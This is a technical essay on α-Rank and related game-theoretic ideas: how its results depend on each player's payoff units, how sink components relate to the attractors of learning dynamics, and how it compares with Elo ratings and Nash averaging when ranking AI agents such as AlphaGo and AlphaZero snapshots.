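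Multiplying player 1's utilities by any number k slightly above 1 has the same effect as multiplying them by ten. The smallest payoff loss needed to leave (O,O) is still 2, while the smallest needed to leave (M,M) is 2k, so (M,M) gets all the weight in the limit. If k is below 1, (O,O) gets it. The weight is split equally only at k = 1. An analyst could therefore produce either outcome by choosing the units of player 1's utility, without changing anything about the players.

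α-Rank compares a loss to player 1 with a loss to player 2, since the same α multiplies both. That is reasonable when the payoffs have a common unit that matters equally to the two populations, such as offspring in biology, or win rates when the "players" are computer programs. For two people choosing how to spend an evening, the comparison has no basis in their preferences.

### What the invariance theorem assumes

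Omidshafiei and colleagues state that Markov-Conley chains do not change when the payoffs are multiplied by a positive number and a constant is added (a positive affine transformation). This is true of each chain separately, because rescaling leaves every arrow in place and the moves along the arrows keep their probabilities. But this invariance doesn't determine how α-Rank divides the time between several chains.

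Pieroth and Bichler make a stronger claim about their α-Rank-collections, which average α-Rank over a probability distribution of utility functions. They cite Harsanyi and Selten's argument that every solution concept should be invariant to positive affine transformations of the players' utilities. In Theorem 1, they assert that the collection stays the same if all players' values for the outcomes are multiplied by the same positive factor and shifted by the same constant. According to the theorem, the factor and constant can differ between players if each player's utility depends only on that player's own values.

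Battle of the Sexes meets the conditions of both parts. Each player has three values: one for being together at their favourite place, one for being together at the other place, and one for being apart. If the probability distribution puts all its weight on a single set of values, the α-Rank-collection is the α-Rank distribution. Multiplying player 1's values by ten should then change nothing, but it moves the limit from an equal split to (M,M) alone.

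The proof in their Appendix A works for a common factor, which has the same effect as multiplying α by that factor and so makes no difference in the limit. The constant drops out because each payoff is a weighted average of a player's values for the outcomes, so adding a constant to those values adds it to every payoff.

Pieroth and Bichler write only that "repeating the steps above" gives the result for separate factors, but those steps do not carry over. When only player 1's values are multiplied by ten, player 1 moves as if α were ten times as large while player 2 still moves at the old α, and no single α reproduces both.

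Each transition probability has the same limit before and after the change. But in that limit the populations never leave (O,O) or (M,M), so any mixture of the two is stationary. The mixture that α-Rank approaches depends on how fast the probabilities of leaving shrink. In the rescaled game, these probabilities shrink like e^(−98α) at (O,O) and e^(−147α) at (M,M).

The second part of the theorem does hold if every game in the collection has a single sink component, because the limiting chain then has only one stationary distribution, but it can fail when there are several. Pieroth and Bichler write that their approach, unlike auction theory, needs no comparison of utilities between people, but α-Rank makes such a comparison whenever it weighs one sink component against another. They recognize that the limiting distribution can jump when utilities change slightly. In Battle of the Sexes it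 jumps at k = 1, where the two players' scales happen to match.

### Two ways to remove the units

One remedy is to use the infinite-α chain with a small perturbation that gives every harmful move the same probability ε, however much it lowers the payoff. Rowland and colleagues describe the perturbation only in words, but *Estimating α-Rank by Maximizing Information Gain* gives a formula for the single-population version. A mutant takes over with probability 1 − ε if its payoff is larger, ε if it is smaller, and 1/2 if the two are equal. The evolutionary model uses 1/m for ties, so the two versions can also differ in games with ties.

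In Battle of the Sexes with two populations, each equilibrium has two transitions out, each with probability ε, and each mismatch has two transitions back to an equilibrium, each with probability 1 − ε. The stationary distribution gives (1 − ε)/2 to each equilibrium and ε/2 to each mismatch. The calculation doesn't depend on the scale of player 1's payoffs, so the equilibria stay tied when those payoffs are multiplied by ten.

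The examples in OpenSpiel's *α-Rank* use a finite α instead, either fixed at 100 or swept over several values. In Battle of the Sexes with a population of 50 and α = 100, the probability of leaving (O,O) is about 10⁻⁴²⁵⁶. Double-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, which disconnects the two equilibria again. Pieroth and Bichler handle this by doubling α until there is no longer a unique stationary distribution, then keeping the last value that worked.

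Equal values of ε remove the dependence on payoff units, but they make the result depend on which options the analyst lists. Suppose player 2 can also stay at home, which is worth −1 to player 2 whatever player 1 does, and player 1 would then rather be alone at the opera than alone at the movies. Player 2 never has a reason to stay at home, but the option adds one more possible mistake at each equilibrium, after which the populations are more likely to drift to the opera. With equal ε, the share of (O,O) rises from 1/2 to 17/32 in the limit. With a large α and the original payoffs, the tie remains, because player 2 loses at least 3 by staying at home, while the smallest loss from a mistake that leads out of either equilibrium is still 2.

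One could also keep a finite α and rescale each player's utilities so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Multiplying one player's utilities by ten then has no effect. In the original game, the smallest loss from deviating is 2/3 at both equilibria, so they tie. But if player 2 can stay at home, player 2's scale has to stretch to include the −1. The loss from leaving (O,O) then shrinks to 1/2, while the smallest loss from leaving (M,M) is still 2/3, so all the weight moves to (M,M). The choice between the equilibria would therefore depend on an outcome that practically never happens.

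### Risk dominance and stochastic stability

Economists had criteria for choosing between equilibria long before α-Rank, some of which use cardinal utilities without comparing them between players. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced *risk dominance* in their 1988 book on equilibrium selection. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each player would suffer by deviating from it alone. Roughly, it is the safer choice for players who are unsure which equilibrium the other expects.

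Risk dominance compares the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, this product is 3 × 2 = 6 at (O,O) and 2 × 3 = 6 at (M,M), so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other. Multiplying player 1's utilities by ten raises both products to 60, so the tie remains. α-Rank at large α instead compares the smaller of the two losses at each equilibrium. Changing one player's units multiplies both products by the same factor, but it can change which player has the smaller loss.

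Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), and Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, in a paper of the same year, reached similar results with models of learning in which players usually choose a good reply to others' recent choices but occasionally make a mistake by choosing at random. An outcome is *stochastically stable* if the share of time players spend there does not shrink to zero as the probability of mistakes does. Every mistake has the same small probability, as in the ε-version of α-Rank, but it usually takes more than one mistake to upset an equilibrium, and the payoffs determine how many.

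Suppose everyone in two large populations goes to the opera. If a share q of player 2's population is at the opera, player 1 expects 3q there and 2(1 − q) at the movies, and so prefers the opera as long as q is above 2/5. Player 1's population would therefore switch only if at least 60% of player 2's population went to the movies by mistake. If a share p of player 1's population is at the opera, player 2 expects 2p there and 3(1 − p) at the movies, so mistakes by 40% of player 1's population are enough to make player 2's population switch. Leaving (O,O) therefore takes mistakes by at least 40% of one population. The same is true of (M,M), so the two outcomes tie.

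If player 1's utilities are ten times as large, player 1 compares 30q with 20(1 − q), and the threshold is still 2/5. The number of mistakes depends on the ratio of a player's own gains to losses, so the units cancel. In two-by-two games, Young's stochastically stable outcome is the risk-dominant one under mild conditions, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob get the same result for symmetric games. α-Rank has no such threshold, because it considers only one rare mutation at a time in otherwise uniform populations.

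### A stag hunt with one population and with two

In symmetric two-by-two games, both players lose the same amount by leaving an equilibrium alone, so α-Rank with two populations selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the *stag hunt*, a hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. A hunter who chooses stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing otherwise. A hunter who leaves the stag equilibrium alone loses 4 − 3 = 1, while one who leaves the hare equilibrium alone loses 3. At large α, α-Rank therefore puts all the weight on the hare equilibrium. If the stag is worth 10 to each hunter, the loss from leaving the stag equilibrium is 7, and α-Rank puts all the weight there instead. The switch occurs when the stag is worth 6 to each hunter, as with risk dominance.

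Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium to the hare equilibrium even when the stag is worth only 4. Harsanyi and Selten called this kind of agreement payoff dominance and gave it priority over risk dominance. It requires only each player's ranking of whole outcomes. The preference graph doesn't contain these rankings, and with equal ε and two populations, stag and hare tie whatever the stag is worth. In Battle of the Sexes, payoff dominance doesn't select an equilibrium because the players disagree about which one is better.

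The single-population version, which OpenSpiel's examples use automatically for symmetric games, uses different payoffs. As Omidshafiei and colleagues define it, two individuals with strategies τ and σ play each other, and who copies whom depends on their payoffs M(τ,σ) and M(σ,τ), where M(τ,σ) is what τ earns against σ. When a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter earns 0 and the hare hunter earns 3, so the stag hunter tends to copy the hare hunter. The formula doesn't use the payoff that two stag hunters earn together. At α = 0.1 and a population of 50, the population spends over two million times as long at hare as at stag, whether that payoff is 4 or 1,000.

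The result is different if individuals compare the average payoffs they earn from playing everyone else in the population. Let the stag be worth A, and suppose k of the 50 individuals hunt stag. Each stag hunter earns A(k − 1)/49, and each hare hunter earns 3. The number of stag hunters is e^(αd) times as likely to rise as to fall, where d = A(k − 1)/49 − 3. Multiplying these odds for k from 1 to 49 shows that one stag hunter is e^(α(24A − 147)) times as likely to take over a hare population as one hare hunter is to take over a stag population. Stag therefore ranks higher if A is above 6.125, which is close to the risk-dominance threshold of 6.

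The Hawk-Dove game with costly fights shows the problem more clearly. Hawk earns 2 against Dove and Dove earns 0 against Hawk, so the single-population version gives Hawk all the weight. But two Hawks earn −1 each, and either would do better by switching to Dove, so the all-Hawk population is not at a Nash equilibrium. Pieroth and Bichler found that with a separate population for each player, α-Rank divides the time equally between the two equilibria with one Hawk and one Dove.

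John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy* in 1973. A strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every mutant τ, either σ earns more against σ than τ does, or the two earn the same against σ and σ earns more against τ than τ earns against itself. Hawk fails this test. In the stag hunt with a stag worth 4, both stag and hare pass, because stag earns 4 against stag while hare earns 3, and hare earns 3 against hare while stag earns 0. In games with separate roles, such as Battle of the Sexes, the stable outcomes are the strict equilibria, so (O,O) and (M,M) both qualify. Evolutionary stability doesn't depend on payoff units, but it doesn't choose between these two outcomes.

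The single-population shortcut is harmless when payoffs are win rates. A program's win rate against a copy of itself is 1/2, and two programs' win rates against each other add up to 1. A mutant program therefore beats the resident exactly when it does better against the resident than the resident does against itself.

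## Shapley's game and a three-player cube: do preferences predict where learning ends?

α-Rank takes its scores from a random walk on the preference graph, but Omidshafiei and colleagues wanted to describe more than random walks. They argue that players who learn from experience often never reach a Nash equilibrium, so a solution concept should describe where learning does lead. They use the sink components of the preference graph as an approximation of that. If the approximation is good, an analyst who knows only the direction of each player's preferences can predict the long-run outcomes of learning. How good it is depends on the game.

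### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a small game in which learning fails to reach the equilibrium. Two players each choose A, B or C. With the row player's payoff first, one version is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| C | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players want to avoid choosing the same letter, but they disagree about which mismatch is best. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses every letter with probability 1/3 and gets an average payoff of 1.

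At (A,B) the row player gets 1 and would get 2 by switching to C. At (C,B) the column player gets 1 and would get 2 by switching to A. Continuing in this way leads through all six mismatches:

(A,B) → (C,B) → (C,A) → (B,A) → (B,C) → (A,C) → (A,B)

Each of these profiles has only one improving move, which leads to the next profile, so the six form the only sink component. At infinite α, α-Rank gives each of them 1/6. Each player uses every letter a third of the time, as in the Nash equilibrium, but the players never choose the same letter, while in the equilibrium they match a third of the time. Their payoffs add up to 3 at every profile in the cycle and average 2 in total in the equilibrium.

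Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's past choices. He proved that play in this game cycles through the six mismatches instead of settling at the equilibrium. As Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) recount in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, later researchers found the same cycle under many other learning rules, including the replicator dynamics.

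The replicator dynamics describe very large populations, one for each player. The share of a strategy grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in its population:

rate of change of a share = share × (the strategy's payoff − the population's average payoff)

The same equation describes an individual learner if we read the shares as probabilities. It is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm that repeatedly raises the probability of strategies with high payoffs. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so a mixture of two pure profiles that differ only in one player's strategy remains a mixture of those two. It moves towards the profile that this player prefers. The preference graph therefore shows the direction of the replicator dynamics along the edges of the space of mixed profiles. The conjecture below is about whether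 these directions also determine what happens inside the space.

### Chain components and Conley's theorem

In matching pennies, let x be the share of heads in the row population and y the share in the column population. The equations become x′ = x(1 − x)(4y − 2) and y′ = y(1 − y)(2 − 4x), where primes denote rates of change. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along any path, so each path that starts inside the square, away from the equilibrium at (1/2, 1/2), is a closed loop around the equilibrium and does not converge to it.

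There are infinitely many loops, and no single one is the outcome of the game. Conley handled such problems by allowing small nudges. We follow a path for a long time, move the state a tiny distance, follow the new path for a long time, and so on. Two points belong to the same *chain component* if we can get from each to the other in this way, however small the nudges have to be and however long we have to wait between them. In matching pennies, nudges lead from any loop to any other, so the whole square is one chain component. The coordination game with two drivers has five chain components, which are the four pure profiles and the mixed equilibrium. After a nudge at a mismatch, the drivers can move to a matched outcome, but small nudges never bring them back.

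In Conley's theorem, the chain components are the parts of a system where paths can return to their starting points, sometimes only with the help of small nudges. Everywhere else, one can define a quantity that always decreases along paths, so they never return.

A sink chain component is a chain component that no nudged path leaves. It is *asymptotically stable* if paths that start nearby stay nearby and approach it, and an invariant set with this property is an *attractor*. Theorem 2.4.24 of Omidshafiei and colleagues shows that every asymptotically stable sink chain component of the replicator dynamics contains at least one Markov-Conley chain, the random walk that α-Rank uses within a sink component. This is the formal link between α-Rank and learning, but it is fairly loose because a chain component might contain two sink components, or a large region that has little to do with either.

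### The conjecture

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras, two of the inventors of α-Rank, proposed in 2019 that the link is much tighter and that the preference graph determines the attractors. Biggar and Shames made the idea precise in 2023. In their weaker conjecture, each attractor contains exactly one sink component, and each sink component lies in an attractor. (Here an attractor means a minimal one, with no smaller attractor inside it.)

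Their stronger conjecture is that the attractors are exactly the contents of the sink components. The *content* of a sink component is the set of all mixed profiles that give no probability to any pure profile outside it. In Shapley's game, the content is the six edges of the cycle, along which one player mixes two letters and the other plays the third. It includes no profile where both players mix, because they would sometimes choose the same letter, which is outside the component.

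Biggar and Shames proved part of this, that every attractor contains a sink component. In suitable coordinates the replicator dynamics preserve volume, so no set in the interior of the space can attract everything around it. The same is true on each face, so an attractor must contain at least one pure profile. It must also contain every profile that the arrows lead to from there, because states on an edge move along the arrow, and following the arrows leads to a sink component. A game therefore has finitely many attractors, which nobody had known before.

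They also proved the stronger conjecture for two-player zero-sum games, where the content of the single sink component is the only attractor. This result covers rock-paper-scissors and the four-agent tournament, and it supports using α-Rank on win rates.

### Two learners who move at once

*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) refuted both conjectures. Its counterexamples use a *local source*, a point in the content of a sink component that repels nearby paths within some smaller part of the game.

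Suppose the two drivers' coordination game is part of a larger game whose other strategies put (L,L), (R,R) and the mismatch (L,R) in one sink component but leave the other mismatch, (R,L), outside it. At (L,R), each driver would like to switch. If only one does, they reach a matched outcome and stay in the component. Each arrow represents a move by one player, so the graph has no path from (L,R) to (R,L).

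But learners change their probabilities gradually, and both can do so at once. Let w be each driver's probability of having switched. Switching is better if the other driver has not switched, so its advantage is (1 − w) − w, and the replicator equation is w′ = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w). From any small positive value, w rises towards 1/2, where (R,L) has a probability of 1/4. Any attractor that contains (L,R) must include this path and its end point, which are outside the content of the component, so the stronger conjecture is false.

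To refute the weaker one, Biggar and Papadimitriou use a game with three players in which three learners move together from one sink component to another. In the relevant part of the game, each player has an old and a new strategy. A player gains 1 by switching if neither or both of the others have switched, and loses 1 if exactly one has. Starting from the profile where everyone plays the old strategy, one player switches and then nobody else wants to, so no arrows lead to the profile where everyone plays the new one. If all three switch with the same probability w, however, the average advantage of switching is

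(1 − w)² − 2w(1 − w) + w² = (1 − 2w)²,

which is never negative. So w rises to 1/2, and the slightest nudge beyond that point sends it on to 1. In the full game, these two profiles belong to different sink components. Any attractor that contains the first must also contain the second, though not the other way round. The first component therefore has no attractor to itself, and the game has fewer attractors than sink components.

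This construction needs at least three players, because in a two-player game a path of arrows always leads from a source to a sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou refute the weaker conjecture for two players with a longer route through three mixed points. The direction of learning between neighbouring mixed points on that route depends on the payoffs as well as the arrows.

They proved that the content of a sink component with a local source is never an attractor. They left open the converse, that every sink component whose content is not an attractor has a local source.

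### What a stable outcome must look like

*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each player keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned and favours the strategies with the highest totals. A penalty term keeps the player from putting all the probability on the leading strategy too soon. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamics.

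A set of pure profiles is *closed under better replies* if no player can leave it by a move that is at least as good for that player. Abbadi and colleagues proved that the pure profiles in any attractor form such a set. For stable sets, where paths that start nearby stay nearby, they proved that no player can leave the set's pure profiles by a strictly better move.

The proof for stable sets shows how learners would leave a set that is not closed. Suppose one player would gain by moving out. We start the other players with such large leads for their current strategies that they hardly change for a long time. Meanwhile, the total for the first player's better strategy grows steadily until it overtakes the total for the current one, and the player leaves the set.

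The converse holds for subgames, the games that remain when each player keeps only some strategies. If a subgame is closed under better replies, its content is an attractor. When a player's opponents stay inside the subgame, each of the player's outside strategies does worse than every inside one by at least some fixed margin. The margin is nearly as large when the opponents almost always stay inside, so the probabilities of the outside strategies shrink.

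The smallest example is a strict Nash equilibrium. Abbadi and colleagues show that if a game has no ties and a path of arrows leads from every profile to a pure equilibrium, the minimal attractors are exactly the strict equilibria, so preferences are enough to identify them. They cite a result that most games with many players, few strategies per player and at least one pure equilibrium meet these conditions.

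### The cube

Closed sets that are not subgames can behave differently, and Abbadi and colleagues found an example with only three players and two strategies each. Player 1 chooses front or back, player 2 left or right, and player 3 top or bottom, so the eight pure profiles are the corners of a cube. The arrows for players 1 and 2 are:

```
Player 3 plays top        Player 3 plays bottom

(F,L) --> (F,R)           (F,L) --> (F,R)
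  ^         |               ^         |
  |         v               |         v
(B,L) <-- (B,R)           (B,L) --> (B,R)

F front, B back           L left, R right
```

Player 3 gains 10 by choosing bottom at front-left, is indifferent at front-right, and loses 1 by choosing bottom at back-left or back-right. No arrow leads into back-left-bottom. The other seven profiles are all reachable from one another, so they form the only sink component, and α-Rank gives back-left-bottom a score of zero at infinite α. The component's content is the three faces of the cube that do not touch this corner.

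When player 3 plays top, the other two are playing matching pennies. If they both randomize equally, each of their four combinations has probability 1/4, and player 3's average gain from choosing bottom is (10 + 0 − 1 − 1)/4 = 2. Player 3 therefore starts to play bottom whichever combination comes up, including back-left, where bottom is the worse choice.

In the graph, player 3 moves down from front-left and stays up at back-left. But a learner who responds to averages cannot choose differently at the two positions. Nobody gains by moving to back-left-bottom, yet the three players still reach it because they randomize independently.

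The prediction could still hold if players 1 and 2 left the middle of the top face quickly, but they move too slowly. Suppose the replicator dynamics start with both at 50% and player 3 playing bottom with a tiny probability. However tiny that probability is at the start, by the time it reaches 10%, players 1 and 2 are still within three percentage points of 50%, and back-left-bottom has a probability of more than 2%. Paths that start arbitrarily close to the three faces therefore move a fixed distance away, so the content of the sink component is not even stable. Abbadi and colleagues prove this instability for every rule in their family.

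The attractor in this game is larger than the three faces but does not include the profile back-left-bottom, so no list of pure profiles describes it. The middle of the top face is a local source, so the example does not settle Biggar and Papadimitriou's open question. It only rules out a stricter version, that every unstable sink component has a local source that is a pure profile.

### Adding up the gains

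Abbadi and colleagues also give a condition on payoffs that guarantees stability. Under the replicator dynamics, the probability of a pure profile is a product of shares, one for each player, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates. The probability of a profile α therefore grows at a rate equal to the players' total gain from switching to their parts of α, each on their own. If the players are currently at a pure profile β, this total is

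Φ(β, α) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)],

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and (αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) is the profile in which player i alone has switched from β to α. At a mixed profile, the growth rate is the average of Φ over the pure profiles that might come up. (The α in this formula is a profile and has nothing to do with the ranking intensity.)

A set H of pure profiles is *resilient to aggregate deviations* if Φ(β, α) ≤ 0 for every β in H and every α outside it. If H is also closed under better replies, its content is an attractor of the replicator dynamics. If the inequality is strict, the result extends to a wider range of learning rules. A computer can check the condition directly from the payoff table.

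In the cube, the only profile outside the sink component is back-left-bottom. The gains from switching towards it are:

| Current profile | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| front-left-top | −1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| front-right-top | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| back-left-top | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| back-right-top | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| front-left-bottom | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| front-right-bottom | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
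| back-right-bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The condition fails only in the first row. If we replace player 3's gain of 10 with a smaller positive number h, a variation not in the paper, no arrow changes and Φ in the first row becomes h − 1. If h is at most 1, the set is resilient and the three faces are an attractor. At the middle of the top face, player 3's average gain from choosing bottom is (h − 2)/4, so the paths still escape if h is above 2. For h between 1 and 2, neither argument determines whether they escape. The same preference graph can therefore have a stable or an unstable sink component, depending on how much player 3 likes a single outcome.

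Payoffs can affect learning even when the attractors are the same. Abbadi and colleagues plot learning paths for four games that have the same preference graph and differ in one payoff. In all four, the only attractor is the whole space, so it doesn't narrow down where learning ends. But the paths move toward different faces and become more complicated from one game to the next.

Φ also adds up the gains of different players, so rescaling one player's payoffs can change the result even when no preferences change. α-Rank has the same weakness when it chooses between sink components. In Shapley's game, moving from (B,C) towards (A,A) would gain the row player 1 and lose the column player 1, so Φ is zero. Abbadi and colleagues checked the remaining cases and found none above zero, so the six-profile cycle is resilient. If we double the row player's payoffs, which changes none of that player's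 preferences, the sum becomes 2 − 1 = 1 and the cycle fails the test.

The cycle in Shapley's game is still an attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved in 2026 that whenever a sink component is a simple cycle, it is an attractor of the replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. Their result also covers a six-profile cycle in a three-player version of matching pennies that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game relied on special payoffs or symmetry. In both games, the direction of preferences is enough to predict where learning ends, and a failed resilience test does not indicate whether the cycle is stable.

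However, the arrows do not predict how long learners stay at each profile. α-Rank gives each of the six mismatches 1/6, but replicator paths stay longer and longer near each one as they approach the cycle, so the share of time spent near each one never settles. The running average of past play keeps moving around a six-sided loop called the Shapley polygon.

### Which sink component a path reaches

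When a game has several sink components, where learners end up usually depends on where they start. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) propose in *Swim till You Sink* that a game be treated as a rule that turns a probability distribution over starting points into a distribution over sink components.

For players who start at pure profiles, Hakim and colleagues use a Markov chain on the preference graph to calculate where learning ends. The chance of each improving move is proportional to the player's gain, a rule they derive as the limit of a noisy version of the replicator dynamics. Moves between equally good options have a vanishingly small chance ε, because without a payoff difference the state only drifts at random between the two profiles, taking about 1/σ² steps of size σ to cross.

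Ties make the calculation harder because the chain can leave some groups of profiles only through a tie. It stays in such a group for so long that its starting point within the group stops mattering, so the algorithm merges the group into a single state. The probability of leaving by each exit depends on how much time the chain spends next to it. The algorithm repeats this until no such groups are left, then solves the rest by ordinary methods. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of arrows. There is no such algorithm for mixed starting points, so Hakim and colleagues estimate the distribution by simulating many paths.

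The method predates the refutation of the conjecture and assumes that every path ends in a sink component. In the three-player game where learning can lead from one sink component to another, it would treat both as final and assign a probability to each. In the cube, it would assign probability 1 to learners ending up among the seven profiles.

The method also compares gains between players, but this matters less than in α-Rank. In Battle of the Sexes, players who start at different places are equally likely to end up together at either one. If we multiply player 1's utilities by ten and start with player 1 at the opera and player 2 at the movies, player 1 gains 20 by moving and player 2 gains 2, so they end up at the movies with probability 10/11. If they start the other way around, the gains are 30 and 3, and they end up at the opera with probability 10/11. When all four starting profiles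 are equally likely, these effects cancel and each outcome still has probability 1/2. After the same rescaling, α-Rank at large α puts all the weight on the movies.

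## Go, chess and soccer programs: ranking AI agents from match results

Match results between computer programs suit α-Rank because a win rate means the same thing for every program and the analyst doesn't have to choose units for each player's utility. But the analyst still has to decide which agents to include, and this choice can affect the ranking as much as the results do.

### Empirical games

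A strategy for Go specifies a move for every position that might arise, so there are too many strategies to list. An *empirical game*, or meta-game, replaces them with a short list of agents. Each player chooses an agent, and the payoffs are the agents' measured results. With seven Go programs, the game is a seven-by-seven table of win rates.

Researchers first used empirical games in the early 2000s to simplify economic problems such as continuous auctions and automated trading. The payoffs usually come from simulation. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* describes fixing the agent that each player uses, running the underlying game many times and averaging each player's payoff.

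An empirical game describes only the agents in it. The top-ranked of seven Go programs may lose to an eighth, and adding the eighth can change the ranking of the other seven.

### The 2019 tests

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank on existing results from Go, chess, simulated soccer and poker. The Go data came from seven versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Each version used one, two or all three of AlphaGo's components: a policy network that suggested moves, a value network that judged positions, and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. At large α, the version with all three had a score of 1 and the others had 0. There were no cycles, and from any starting version the population eventually reached the full one. Earlier researchers had drawn the same conclusion from plots of the replicator dynamics, but each plot can show only three agents, so covering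 every group of three among the seven takes 35 plots.

The chess test was much larger. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and Omidshafiei and colleagues took 56 snapshots of it during training. The top scores were:

| Share of training completed | α-Rank score |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.39 |
| 93.9% | 0.22 |
| 98.7% | 0.19 |
| 94.7% | 0.14 |
| 86.4% | 0.05 |
| 88.8% | 0.01 |

The other 50 snapshots scored about zero. The order mostly follows training time, but the snapshot at 86.4% came fifth, ahead of those at 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%.

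"α-Rank: Multi-Agent Evaluation by Evolution" also ranks ten soccer agents from their match results. Each agent controlled a team of two players in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At large α, six agents had positive scores (0.42, 0.17, 0.16, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.04), because many groups of agents beat each other in cycles. The top three were the agents that the developers of the soccer environment had identified as the strongest.

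The poker experiments covered games with separate roles. In Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, each player could use one of four strategies. Strategy 0 played at random, and strategies 1 to 3 were approximate best replies to the other players' earlier strategies. With three players there are 64 profiles. The top profile, in which the first player used strategy 2, scored 0.22, and the profile in which everyone used strategy 3 came second with 0.14. With four players there are 256 profiles. The highest score was only 0.08, and the profile in which everyone used strategy 3 came fifth.

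The result for Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, was odder. Each of the two players had three strategies, taken from successive stages of a training algorithm. α-Rank put all the weight on the profile in which both players used their earliest strategies, so neither player could gain by switching alone to a later one.

### Checking a ranking without a right answer

These tests cannot show that α-Rank's rankings are correct, because there is no true ranking to compare them with. In the AlphaGo test, one agent was better than all the others, so any reasonable method would put it first. In chess, training time is a rough standard, and the top four snapshots all come from the last 7% of training. But training time cannot settle whether the 86.4% snapshot deserved fifth place. At infinite α, an older snapshot can get a positive score by narrowly beating just one of the leading snapshots, because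 the margin doesn't matter.

All the tests also start from tables of match results, so none of them checks whether an evolving population would use each agent for the share of time its score predicts.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states that no general quantitative measure exists of how good a rating method is. Researchers therefore list properties that a good method should have and prove which methods have them. α-Rank differs from its rivals in whether it can represent cycles and whether copying an agent changes the ratings.

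### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess, gives each player a single number. A player with rating r is predicted to beat a player with rating s with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((s − r)/400)).

After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by the difference between the actual and predicted results, multiplied by a constant that is usually 16 or 32. An unexpected win therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one.

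Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proved in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that Elo ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total. Elo therefore ranks players by total wins if everyone plays everyone else equally often. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies have the same total and so the same rating, and Elo gives rock a 50% chance of beating paper.

In 2018, Karl Tuyls and other researchers reported a real cycle between two versions of AlphaGo and Zen, a Go program from outside the AlphaGo family. Balduzzi and colleagues used it to test Elo's predictions. The version of AlphaGo with only a value network beat the version with only a policy network 70% of the time. The policy version won every game against Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to eight programs, including these three, gave the wrong favourite in two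 of the three pairings:

| Pairing | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% |

Single ratings cannot give the right favourite in all three pairings, because each program would need a higher rating than the next one around the cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues extended Elo by giving each program two more numbers that describe its place in cycles. The extended version predicted 72%, 98% and 46%, which gave the right favourite each time. For these three programs alone, α-Rank at infinite α gives each a score of 1/3.

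### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed *Nash averaging*, which rates agents by how well they do against an equilibrium mix of agents. It first computes the log-odds of each pairing, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. A 50% win rate has log-odds of 0, and a 99% win rate has log-odds of 4.6. Two imaginary players then each pick an agent, and each player's payoff is the log-odds of their agent against the other's. This game is symmetric and zero-sum, so in equilibrium each player picks a mix of agents that no other mix beats on average. An agent's rating is its average log-odds against that mix.

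Some games have several equilibria. Nash averaging uses the one with the greatest *entropy*, which spreads probability most evenly. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that these games have exactly one such equilibrium.

In the four-agent tournament, where α-Rank gives A, B, C and D scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. If the favored agent in each pairing wins 99% of the time, A, B and C each gain 4.6 against one of the other two and lose 4.6 against the other, so all three have a rating of 0. D beats A and loses to B and C, so its rating is (4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/3, or about −1.5. Nash averaging therefore ties A, B and C and places D below them.

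The ratings can jump when the results change slightly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, three agents form a cycle, and the margin by which agent 1 loses to agent 3 is gradually reduced. As long as agent 1 loses, all three ratings are 0. Once agent 1 beats agent 3, it beats everyone, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on agent 1, and agent 2's rating falls from 0 to −1.5. α-Rank at infinite α jumps at the same point, from a score of a third for each agent to a score of 1 for agent 1.

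### Adding a copy of one agent

Researchers often test several versions of the same program, and some of them may play almost identically. Elo ratings are sensitive to such *clones*. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. If there are ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time. Most of A's and C's matches are then close contests with copies of B, and these outweigh A's large advantage over C.

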